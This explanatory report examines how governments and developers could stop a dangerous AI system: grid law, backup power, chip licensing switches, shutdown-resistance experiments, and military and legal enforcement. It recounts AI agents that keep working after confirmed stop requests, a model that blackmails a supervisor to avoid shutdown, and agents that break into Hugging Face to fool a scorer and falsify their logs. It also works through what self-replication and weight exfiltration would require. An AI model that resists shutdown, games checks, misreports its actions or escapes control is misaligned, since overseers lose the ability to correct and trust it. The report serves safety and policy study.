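Locating the agent is hard partly because running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. A dangerous system could therefore run in buildings that are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have produced it. Officials who know every large training site in the country might still not know which building to disconnect.

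American electricity law exists mainly to keep the power on. Utilities must serve all customers in their territory, as Klass and Owen (2026) explain in *Allocating Electricity*. A utility can generally disconnect a customer at once if the customer's faulty equipment might start a fire, but the wiring may be fine in a building that houses an AI agent attacking hospitals. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) points out that the rules weren't written for an urgent need to disconnect an industrial site, or for a computing facility that could suddenly endanger people thousands of miles away. A court might eventually order the disconnection, but by then the agent might have copied itself elsewhere.

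Grid operators, which balance supply and demand across whole regions, have little more authority than the utilities. In August, PJM, the largest in the United States, proposed an emergency procedure that would move data centres onto their own generators before households lost power. PJM said it currently had no authority to curtail power to those sites, according to a Reuters report reposted on Slashdot. In October, federal regulators rejected a plan to make data centres bear more of the burden of power shortages (Kyrylenko, 2026, *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency*). PJM's proposal would have done little to stop a dangerous AI system, because it was designed to keep the data centres running on their own generators.

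The closest federal power is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which Congress passed in 1935. It lets the energy secretary compel companies to generate electricity or connect to one another in an emergency. *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE's Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026), a summary by the law firm Benesch, notes that Energy Department regulations define an emergency as an unexpected shortage of electricity. A rogue AI system does not meet that definition, and an order to disconnect a customer would do nearly the opposite of what the section provides for.

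The government has stretched this section before. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how the Trump administration has used authority meant for wartime and sudden emergencies to stop utilities from retiring old coal plants. Benesch counts more than 40 such orders and extensions since May 2025. On 11 September 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the first order for the J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan, calling the section a "limited backstop mechanism". By then the plant had stayed available more than 15 months past its planned closing date. The Department of Energy issued another order for the same plant on 14 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE Orders Campbell Coal Plant Kept Available Into 2027*.

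An official who wanted to cut off a data centre's power might likewise act first and lose in court later. But the utility would have to cooperate, and its lawyers would know how narrowly the court had just read the law. The owner of a coal plant can obey a questionable order by continuing to run the plant, whereas a utility that disconnected one of its largest customers would risk an enormous lawsuit.

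Colgan and colleagues accept that people might quickly disregard legal obstacles if civilisation were at stake. They are more concerned with cases like their hospital hacker, where the danger is serious but not so great that a utility manager would ignore legal advice. This is a persuasive answer to the common view that somebody would simply carry out the shutdown in an emergency, because the people who would have to do it work for private companies and would probably ask whether they were allowed to.

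### Backup power

Disconnecting a data centre from the grid may not stop it, because its operators have spent heavily on backup power. The latest servers contain components that store a little energy and respond within milliseconds, and battery systems take over in under a second, according to Occam Edge's *Dark Gigawatts*. The batteries last long enough for diesel generators to start. Operators usually keep enough fuel on site for a day or more and arrange for further deliveries.

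Colgan and colleagues cite two recent cases in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, has had several such failures. According to Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages*, a fire at a substation in Loudoun County in the summer of 2025 forced the data centres it served to use backup power for several days. If officials had cut the power at that substation to stop an AI agent, the agent could have kept working for most of the week.

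They would then have had to send people to turn off the generators or stop the fuel trucks, and they might as well have sent those people to the emergency switch inside.

Some new data centres barely depend on the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that the analysis firm Occam Edge is tracking 12 projects that will rely mainly on power generated on site, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity. On-site power is not perfectly reliable, and in July a small off-grid centre in Virginia ran on diesel for 24 hours after its gas turbines failed. But the local utility could not have shut that centre down before or after the failure.

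A sudden disconnection can also affect people far from the data centre, because supply and demand on a grid must match from moment to moment. After a power line near Washington went down, 3.1 gigawatts of data centre demand disappeared in about 30 seconds as the centres switched to backup power. Lights flickered from Virginia to Chicago, according to ZURB's *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug*. Officials who wanted to disconnect a very large site would therefore need the grid operator to prepare, or have to reduce the site's demand in steps.

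Electricity may be more useful for checking a halt than for imposing one. A one-gigawatt AI data centre uses about as much power as Boston, and half of that demand can switch on and off every few seconds, according to an executive cited in Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026). The end of a large training run should be easy to see on the meter, but a small amount of internal use would not be. A server with eight AI chips draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so a model that needed ten servers would use about 100 kilowatts, or 0.01 per cent of the site's capacity. An inspector would need to examine the machines to be sure that the model had stopped.

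### Chips that need permission to run

A chip could also be built to stop unless somebody regularly renewed its permission to run. Backup generators would then not keep it running, and nobody would have to reach the building to shut it down.

The most secure version of this idea comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. He proposes to scatter thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks, across each AI chip. Each block controls some simple but essential job, such as adding numbers or directing data from one part of the chip to another. When the chip is switched on, every block starts with an allowance of zero and refuses to do its job. It gets an allowance as follows:

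1. The block generates a random number and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner, to an authority such as a regulator.
2. If the authority approves, it uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature against a matching public key wired into the chip, and adds to its allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops working until it gets another licence.

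The authority halts the chip by not issuing a new licence. Petrie chose this arrangement because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip that is offline, shielded from radio signals and in an unknown place. The random numbers stop the owner from reusing an old licence.

Having thousands of blocks reverses the usual problem in computer security, where the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once. An attacker who disabled a hundred blocks would still have a chip that makes mistakes, so he would have to defeat most of them without damaging the circuits beside them. The blocks are also cheap. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, and Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 billion:

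10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5 per cent of the chip

Petrie's paper describes only a design, which could go into future chips but not those already in data centres. An earlier proposal, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), would be quicker to introduce because it changes the firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. The chip would count its own clock cycles and halt when it had used up a signed allowance. Petrie regards this as the fastest route, but warns that a sophisticated physical attack might need to defeat only one point of protection.

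The parts of a licensing system for AI chips are familiar. Digital signatures are routine, and many chips can already refuse to start with unapproved software. However, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls research on licensing AI chips "nascent". Manufacturers would also need a reason to add a feature that lets someone else disable their product. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), that would probably take a regulation or a treaty.

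These switches could take days to stop a chip. If chips needed a new licence every few minutes, a network failure could shut down harmless services across a country. Petrie therefore suggests licences that last for days, which would leave time to repair the connection or deliver new licences by hand. But a dangerous system could also keep running until its licences ran out. If each licence allowed three days of work at full speed and officials stopped issuing them at a random moment, the average chip would have a day and a half of full-speed work left. Because the blocks count operations instead of hours, a chip with a full allowance could run for 30 days at a tenth of its normal speed. So a hardware switch is better suited to enforcing a long halt or disabling smuggled chips than to stopping an attack in progress.

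Anyone who stole the signing keys could issue unlimited licences, making the switch useless, and anyone who destroyed every copy could permanently disable the chips. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece from July 2026, claims that mandatory kill switches would bring about the disaster they are meant to prevent. That greatly exaggerates the danger of a developer's control over its own service, but the fear is more reasonable if one set of keys controls most of the world's AI chips. Petrie's proposed safeguards include secure backups, different keys for different batches of chips, and a rule that several independent parties must approve each licence.

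That last rule would also determine who could abuse the power. If any three of five governments could renew a licence, a thief would need three keys, and three governments would have to refuse before the chips stopped. If all five had to agree, a thief would need all five keys, but any one government could shut down everybody's chips by refusing to sign. Petrie leaves the choice of authorities open. That choice may well be harder to settle than the engineering, since few countries would want to buy chips that a foreign government could switch off.

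### What is ready now

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list the capabilities that governments might need for a halt and rate how close each one is to working. They describe these ratings as preliminary. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

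They found no technological obstacle to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres, monitoring them continuously, or imposing data-centre controls such as switches that cut off the chips. Gathering AI chips into a few registered data centres and protecting a model's weights from theft would both take significant effort. They gave controls built into the chips, and chips that report their own location, their lowest rating, which is for ideas that lack working prototypes. They also rated software controls and restrictions on home computers as far from ready.

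The capabilities that work today are mostly people with lists, keys and permission to enter a building. A high rating means only that the technology is available, not that anyone has hired the inspectors or compiled the lists. Barnett and colleagues warn that chips will get harder to track the longer governments wait.

They also distinguish between restricting training, the use of finished models, and post-training, the later adjustments that can give a finished model new abilities. If a dangerous model already exists, controls on training come too late, and officials would have to control the machines that can run it, including those at the smaller sites that Colgan and colleagues think would be hard to find.

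### What was missing in past incidents

Perez's study of 1,213 AI incidents gives some idea of which obstacles matter in practice. About 80 per cent of the incidents involved no stop. Where a stop had been possible, legal authority was usually lacking in cases such as deepfakes and fraud, and technical capacity was usually lacking when systems acted as agents or caused physical harm.

Perez sensibly fixed the instructions for his two language models in advance, so he could not adjust the categories to suit his theory. He also had the models classify the incidents separately, so one model's quirks were less likely to determine the result. But language models learn from much of the same text and can make the same mistakes. Their agreement shows that the instructions produce consistent answers, but not that those answers are right. The usual remedy is to have human experts classify a random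 sample of the incidents without seeing the models' answers, then measure how often the experts and the models disagree.

Some of the questions are also difficult for anyone. A short news report about a fraud may not mention that a bank closed the account the next day, so a model could record that no stop occurred. Suppose the models missed a quarter of the real stops and never invented one. The 20 per cent they found would then be three quarters of the true figure:

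20 per cent ÷ 0.75 ≈ 27 per cent

In that case, 73 per cent of the incidents would have had no stop instead of 80 per cent, which would not change the general picture. The judgement about what was missing is less reliable, because the model has to infer what somebody could have done and may have very little information about the equipment involved.

The database is also uneven, because people report incidents that caused harm or attracted attention, while an engineer who stops a misbehaving agent in the first minute may never report it. The 80 per cent figure therefore describes known failures and does not estimate how often people fail to stop AI systems in general.

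Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. California's November plan is a partial exception because it would make developers prepare containment procedures with their cloud providers and let outsiders test those procedures. Perez would fill much of the gap by requiring operators to maintain a means of stopping an agent at every point where someone could halt it, and by giving authorities emergency power over the infrastructure.

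### What an abrupt stop would break

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals postponed operations and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but recovery took days because many computers needed manual repair. The outage was not an ordered shutdown and the computers were not AI systems, but it shows how much harm can follow when many organisations lose the same product at once, and how long that harm can last after the cause is removed.

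The sudden loss of a widely used AI model would be different in some ways, because customers' own computers would keep working. A firm that used the model only to draft emails could write them itself, but a hospital that relied on it to sort urgent messages from patients might need staff who were no longer on duty. A software company might find, as Legion did in June, that it had built its product around something it could no longer use.

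Agents add another problem, because they may be halfway through a task when they are stopped. An agent might have withdrawn money from one account but not yet deposited it in another, or deleted an old database before finishing its replacement.

Customers could switch to a rival's model, but perhaps not all at once. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that demand for AI computing exceeds supply, which leaves little spare capacity when a data centre fails, and that disruption at these sites can spread to other critical systems. If a halted model served a third of the market and its rivals had 5 per cent of their capacity to spare, they could not take on most of its customers. The spare capacity would probably go to those who could pay the most, who might not include hospitals.

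Older industries have worked out how to stop dangerous machinery without causing a second accident. Chemical plant operators shut down a plant in a set sequence, because closing the wrong valve first can raise the pressure somewhere else. The European Union's AI Act similarly requires high-risk AI systems to be able to halt "in a safe state", though Perez notes that the rule doesn't define that state.

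A developer could shut down a frontier model in stages, starting with the access that lets it do harm. The developer might first block the model's agents from running code, moving money or reaching the internet, while still letting people ask the model questions. It would stop accepting new tasks and give staff a few minutes to finish or reverse those in progress. Hospitals and other essential services would move to an older model or a procedure that doesn't use AI, and the developer would then close the service for everyone else. It would keep the weights and activity logs in secure storage.

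A staged halt is safe only if the dangerous part stops first. Suppose an abrupt halt would cost customers $300 million, and one staged over six hours would cost them $50 million, a saving of $250 million. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the system will use those six hours to cause $100 billion of damage, the delay has an expected cost of $100 million and is worth accepting. If the chance is one in a hundred, the expected cost is $1 billion, and officials should stop the system at once.

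Preparation can make this choice easier. A hospital that has practised working without the model can lose it on short notice with much less harm, and the developer can keep a list of the customers who would need the most help. Perez recommends fallbacks that don't depend on AI in case an attempt to stop a system fails, and these would be just as useful after a successful shutdown.

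## Could the AI system itself defeat a shutdown?

A site manager can disconnect a server without the model's agreement. An AI system could defeat a shutdown only by preventing people from ordering it, disabling the means of carrying it out, or running somewhere the order doesn't reach. Current models sometimes ignore a request to stop, usually because they are trying to finish a task. But OpenAI's agents got as far as they did in July 2026 mainly because the people who could have switched them off didn't know what the agents were doing.

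### Why a system might resist

An AI system could resist being switched off without fearing death, because it will usually make more progress on whatever goal it is pursuing if it stays on. Two well-known theoretical results concern when this gives it a reason to interfere with its off switch.

The more reassuring result comes from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. It wants what the person wants but isn't sure what that is. Suppose it thinks its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance of costing the person 10:

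Act at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Switch off: 0

Wait for a person who always judges correctly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best if the person reliably allows good plans and stops bad ones, which gives the robot a reason to leave the switch alone. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which beats acting at once only when e is below 0.4. When a good plan gains as much as a bad one loses, a robot inclined to act should wait only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. For example, a robot that is 99 per cent sure its plan is good would not wait for someone who errs one time in fifty. The result also assumes that the robot shares the person's interests, because the person's judgement is of little use to a robot with some other goal.

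In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley reached a more worrying result about designing an agent that pursues its goals competently, shuts down when someone presses a button, and never tries to influence whether anyone presses it. His theorem rests on six assumptions, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out. Under them, an agent that prefers what it expects from staying on will try to stop anyone from pressing the button, and one that prefers what it expects from being off will try to press it.

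Five of the assumptions are fairly standard conditions on consistent preferences and planning. The other is that the agent cares only about outcomes, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Suppose an agent values staying on at 10 and being off at 0. The chance that someone presses the button is 50 per cent if the agent leaves it alone and 10 per cent if it interferes. Leaving the button alone is therefore worth 5 on average and interfering is worth 9, so an agent that cares only about outcomes interferes. If it also dislikes interfering by more than 4, it leaves the button alone.

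Thorstad notes that his dog would rather eat something disgusting than not eat it, yet drops it when asked. An AI agent might likewise prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when told to. Thorstad also argues that a catastrophe would badly set back many goals, so an agent that resists an ordinary shutdown wouldn't necessarily resist one meant to prevent a disaster. These are good reasons to doubt that resistance is inevitable, but a developer would still need a way to train a model that reliably stops when asked, and a way to check that it will.

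### How today's models respond to a request to stop

Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

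Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance. When the researchers told the models to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Adding that Grok 4 should comply even if this interrupted its task lowered its resistance to 67 per cent. It fell to 2 per cent only when the researchers said that shutting down took priority over every other instruction.

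Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, then told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, and the resistance disappeared, even when they explained that the models would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A model with a drive to survive should have resisted more after hearing that, so confusion about the instructions seems the better explanation for most of the results. It explains Grok 4's behavior less well, because the researchers had told it what to do if a shutdown conflicted with its task. Grok 4 may have put the task first. Thorstad adds that one study of a harmless task gives little evidence of what a system would do if it were about to cause a catastrophe.

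In a newer experiment, *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven current models on more realistic work. They inserted a request to stop into records of software agents partway through a task and noted what the model did next. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its authorised operator. In 63,000 tests across three sets of tasks, the average failure rate ranged from 0.8 to 3.6 per cent.

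Failures were most common on a set of command-line tasks. The researchers also ran these tasks without the signature check and planted fake stop requests in files and data the agents were reading.

| | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no signature check | Obeyed a planted fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 3.8 27B** | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
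| **Kimi K3** | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| **Grok 4.6** | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| **Fable 5** | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5's 23 per cent looks more like caution than defiance, because it ignored nearly all the fake requests as well as many that it couldn't verify. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually stopped when asked, but an attacker who could insert text into its input could usually stop it too. A developer therefore can't make agents safer just by training them to obey anything that looks like a shutdown request, because the agents also need a way to tell who sent it.

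Models sometimes keep working even after confirming that a request to stop is genuine. This accounted for about 61 per cent of the failures in replays of real developers' sessions. When models gave a reason for continuing, it was usually that the task came first, that they had nearly finished, or that the request looked suspicious. When Kimi K3 was told to stop because its budget was running out, it took this as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Nearly a fifth of the failures in the replayed sessions were more innocent, with the model agreeing to stop but choosing the option to postpone.

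Small failure rates matter when there are many agents. If an operator told 1,200 agents to stop and each had a 0.3 per cent chance of carrying on, about four would continue. At Qwen's rate of 11.7 per cent, about 140 would. The operator could still end their processes directly, so a model's refusal alone doesn't defeat a shutdown.

A more dangerous agent would try to keep the operator from sending a shutdown request at all. In a contrived scenario that Anthropic tested in 2025, Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that their test would miss this kind of resistance, because an agent that talked its operator out of sending a request would score as fully compliant. Their test also covers only the goals that a task gives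 a model, and a model might resist harder to protect a goal it had picked up in training.

### What the Hugging Face break-in showed about stopping

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and accessing the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the later security response did not grasp the messages' significance. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led responders to a hacking test in which agents were using an internal service as a message board. OpenAI's technical report says the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

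The agents' activity crashed the same service on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline the next day, removed the agents' access and fixed some of the weaknesses. OpenAI resumed hacking tests on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had found new ways to communicate and reach the internet.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR and Redwood Research, reconstructs what the roughly 1,200 agents did next. Starting on 11 July, about 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face's systems in an attempt to learn how to fool the automatic scorer they believed was checking their work. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, cancelled the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. It had locked out the remaining agents by 13 July.

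When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it still didn't know whose agents had attacked it. The company said it could not tell whether the attacker was using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model. It reported the attack to law enforcement. The next day OpenAI got in touch, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data.

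OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after an alert about suspicious activity in its own network. That was four days after Hugging Face's announcement and nine days after the agents first broke in. Until then, nobody knew which developer should receive a shutdown order, although a government could have told every developer to suspend its hacking tests and check its agents.

Many of the agents had already stopped by the time Hugging Face locked out the rest, and activity had fallen considerably. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of those on the message board went silent at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents probably ended their runs unexpectedly. If so, an interruption unrelated to the attack did much to stop it, and the agents had no opportunity to resist.

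The agents' behaviour doesn't suggest much of a drive to survive. Some volunteered for experiments that risked ending their own runs, because the results might help other agents cheat. When Hugging Face cut off their access, some of those still running waited, and at least one told the others that a credential no longer worked. But agents had also learned to falsify parts of the records of their actions, and the investigators found such changes in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined. These changes were small tests aimed at the scorer, but the same skill could make it harder for an operator to confirm that an agent had stopped. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts, and they warn that it may have misled them.

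Even after OpenAI knew what had happened, it needed time to find everything it had to stop. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models mainly responsible. Two days later, it stopped training and running the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more checkpoint, a saved version of a model from the same family. Finding it took nine days from when OpenAI made the connection, even though the company was cooperating and searching its own computers. OpenAI describes the checkpoint as little used, not hidden.

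Stopping an agent also doesn't remove what it has left behind, so new agents could resume what it had begun. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found secret keys and code from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access to the internal service.

### A faster stop in Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident later the same month and ended it much faster. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking test in which the Institute had deliberately given agents internet access. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

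The Institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July. Within an hour, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. They could do this because the alarm, the test and the machines all belonged to the Institute, so they knew immediately whose agents were involved. The Institute also cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models while it investigated.

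The hour is counted from detection. The unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July, so the agents had up to three days before anyone noticed. Some had left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The Institute admits that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. A second OpenAI or AISI incident might be shorter if the organisation improved its alarms, even if its off switch stayed the same.

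### What a model would need to copy itself

Both organisations could end the runs because the models were still under their control, which would not be true of a model that had copied its weights to someone else's computer.

The AI Security Institute has tested the skills this would take. Its RepliBench tests, published in 2025, cover obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of a model's weights, setting up a copy, and keeping the copy running. Given ten attempts at each task, the best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed more than half the time in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but in only nine groups on the hardest versions. The models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. In December 2025, the Institute reported that two newer models had success rates above 60 per cent on its self-replication tests, but it thought they were unlikely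 to succeed in the real world.

A model has to combine these skills, which is harder than using each one separately. Suppose it has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding at each of the four stages, and success at one stage doesn't affect the others:

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 13 per cent

Ten independent attempts would give the model about a 75 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But each failure might alert someone, so it might not get ten attempts. The test results probably understate what current models can do, because the models tested are older than those behind the July incidents, in which agents found working credentials and created false identities outside any simulation.

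Hardware is another obstacle. Take a model with 1.05 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights, and suppose each takes up one byte. The H200, an Nvidia chip for data centres, has 141 gigabytes of memory:

1.05 trillion parameters × 1 byte = 1,050 gigabytes

8 chips × 141 gigabytes = 1,128 gigabytes

The weights barely fit on eight chips, with 78 gigabytes left over. The model also needs working memory to keep track of each task, so this server could run it but might not handle many long tasks at once. A top gaming graphics card has about 32 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill 33 of them, and a model of this size couldn't run on an ordinary home computer.

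The system would first have to send its weights out of the developer's network. Sending 1,050 gigabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about two hours and twenty minutes. A developer that monitors or limits outgoing data would have a good chance of noticing, as the Institute did with a different kind of transfer in July. A slower transfer might be less conspicuous, but it would give the developer more time to find it.

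Somebody also has to pay for the chips. If each costs $3 an hour to rent, eight cost $24 an hour, or about $210,000 a year. A business could easily pay that, but a copy with no legal identity would have to keep earning or stealing the money and get past a cloud provider's checks on its customers. If it broke into someone else's server instead, it would avoid the rent, but the owner might notice that eight expensive chips were in use. The provider could end a single copy by closing one account, and a hardware failure could also end it. Five copies with different providers would be much less vulnerable, but they would cost over $1 million a year and investigators would have more chances to find one.

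One running copy is therefore far from being a system that only force could stop. It would need a steady income, spare machines and a way to stay hidden, and it would depend on companies that could cut it off once they identified it.

Smaller models need much less hardware. Qwen 3.8 27B, the model that failed to stop most often in the October tests, has 27 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 27 gigabytes and fit on a single gaming graphics card. Anyone can download the model, so it doesn't have to escape. It is much less capable than the largest models, which limits the harm an uncontrolled copy could do. But developers keep getting more ability out of smaller models, and they can often store each parameter in half a byte with some loss of quality. Half-byte storage would shrink the trillion-parameter model to 525 gigabytes, small enough for four H200 chips instead of eight.

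## What would "military-grade intervention" require?

A cloud company can stop an escaped model running on four of its rented chips by closing the account. Suleyman used the phrase "military-grade intervention" about a far more capable system, one that improves itself, sets its own goals, acts alone and gathers resources. Stopping such a system would involve seven tasks, most of them not military.

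| Task | What it involves | Who would mostly do it |
|---|---|---|
| **Detect** | Notice that a system is acting outside its operator's control | Engineers at developers, cloud companies and victims |
| **Attribute** | Find out whose system it is, and whether a person or state is directing it | Engineers, police, intelligence agencies |
| **Locate** | Find every machine that runs or stores a copy | Cloud companies, internet providers, police |
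| **Obtain authority** | Get the owner's consent, a court order or a foreign government's agreement | Lawyers, ministers, diplomats |
| **Act** | Disconnect, switch off or seize the machines | Engineers and police, with soldiers if somebody resists by force |
| **Confirm** | Check that no copy still runs | Engineers and inspectors |
| **Keep it off** | Remove stored copies and stop anyone from restarting them | Police, regulators, diplomats |

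Soldiers can take and hold a building only after someone has identified it. Military intelligence and cyber units could also help trace a system through foreign networks.

Misidentifying the source of an attack could be worse than waiting to respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at RAND, an American research organisation, in which participants played the president's national security team. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the game, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

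The players thought an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the United States might have to move forces towards Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. The government could hardly move forces towards Taiwan while seeking China's help. The players found some steps that made sense either way, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former officials, so the exercises are better evidence of how informed people see the problem than of what a government would do.

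Detection also has to lead to a decision. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Without one, an engineer might notice the danger and still not know whether it justified alerting a minister.

The last task is easy to forget. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes containing a system, so that it can no longer do much harm, from neutralising it. If officials reconnect the networks while a copy survives, nearly all of the danger returns.

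### A company that refuses, in buildings everyone can find

If a judge ordered a developer to stop a model running in three American data centres and the executives refused, the judge could jail them for contempt, but the machines would keep running. The judge could also appoint someone else to shut the model down at the company's expense. US marshals, who enforce federal court orders, could then escort engineers into the buildings.

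Police have raided harder targets than an AI data centre. In September 2019, about 650 German officers raided a former military bunker in Traben-Trarbach, where a hosting company ran servers for illegal online markets several floors underground. They arrested seven people and seized around 200 servers. An AI data centre would be far larger, but its staff would probably be much less willing to risk prison.

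Identifying the right machines in a data centre can be harder than getting into the building. In 2011, FBI agents investigating one customer of a data centre in Virginia took three racks of servers, according to the hosting company, and knocked several unrelated websites offline.

A raid on an AI data centre would need a small team of specialists. A network engineer would first cut the outside connections so the system couldn't copy itself elsewhere. Someone who knew the developer's software would have to identify the model's jobs and preserve its weights and logs. Electricians qualified for high-voltage work would isolate the batteries and generators, and a cooling engineer would keep the coolant moving until the chips had stopped.

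Sending more people is a poor substitute for expertise. A site with 100,000 chips, eight to a server, has 12,500 servers. If unplugging each one takes a minute, a team of twenty would need more than ten hours. An electrician who knows the building could disconnect whole rooms in minutes.

If the developer's own engineers refused to help, the government could turn to the data centre's owner, which is often a separate company, or to equipment suppliers and former employees. The government would be wise to arrange this help before an emergency, because a marshal with a valid order but no engineer might damage the equipment or leave some of it running.

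### Using American troops at home

American law makes it difficult to send soldiers instead of marshals. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. Seizing a company's servers or arresting its managers would normally count as enforcing the law. The Act doesn't cover National Guard troops under a governor's command, so a state could send its own Guard. Federal forces can also lend equipment to police and give them expert advice.

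The main exception is the Insurrection Act, a group of laws dating to 1792. A president can use it when a state asks for help against an insurrection, or without a request when unlawful obstruction or rebellion makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. The president must first issue a proclamation ordering those responsible to disperse.

In the closest precedent, from 1957, Arkansas's governor used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a Little Rock school that a federal court had ordered to admit them. After a mob gathered, President Eisenhower sent about 1,000 paratroopers to enforce the order. A developer whose armed guards turned marshals away would give a president a comparable reason to send troops. If executives only refused to enter a shutdown command, the marshals could still walk in, and it would be hard to argue that the courts had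 failed.

Courts have traditionally given presidents a lot of discretion under the Insurrection Act, but less when they deploy troops without invoking it. In December 2025, the Supreme Court refused to let President Trump deploy National Guard troops around Chicago under a different statute while a lawsuit continued. The Court said the government had not identified any authority for the military to enforce the law in Illinois.

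A president might argue that an AI system attacking the country is a military threat and that stopping it isn't law enforcement. That argument would be stronger if the system had already killed people or if a foreign state were directing it. No court has considered the argument for an AI system.

Troops would therefore be useful against a developer mainly if someone violently resisted the police. They might also guard a site or fly engineers to it.

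### Copies in several countries' clouds

Suppose the developer is cooperating, but the system is running copies of itself through accounts with six cloud companies in four countries. Each company can shut down its copy within minutes once it knows which account to close. Finding the accounts and persuading each company to act would take much longer.

Three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, own a large share of the world's cloud computing. An American court can order them to act on servers they control abroad, although local law may forbid it. An order would often be unnecessary, because a fraudulent account breaks a provider's rules and the provider can close it. Investigators could send every large provider the same technical description and ask for a search.

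Formal requests for evidence from another country are far too slow for dealing with a system that copies itself. In 2013, a White House review group found that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests from abroad. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime offers a faster route by requiring each member to staff a contact point around the clock. But these contacts mainly help preserve evidence and trace suspects, and each member's own law determines whether its police can switch off a server.

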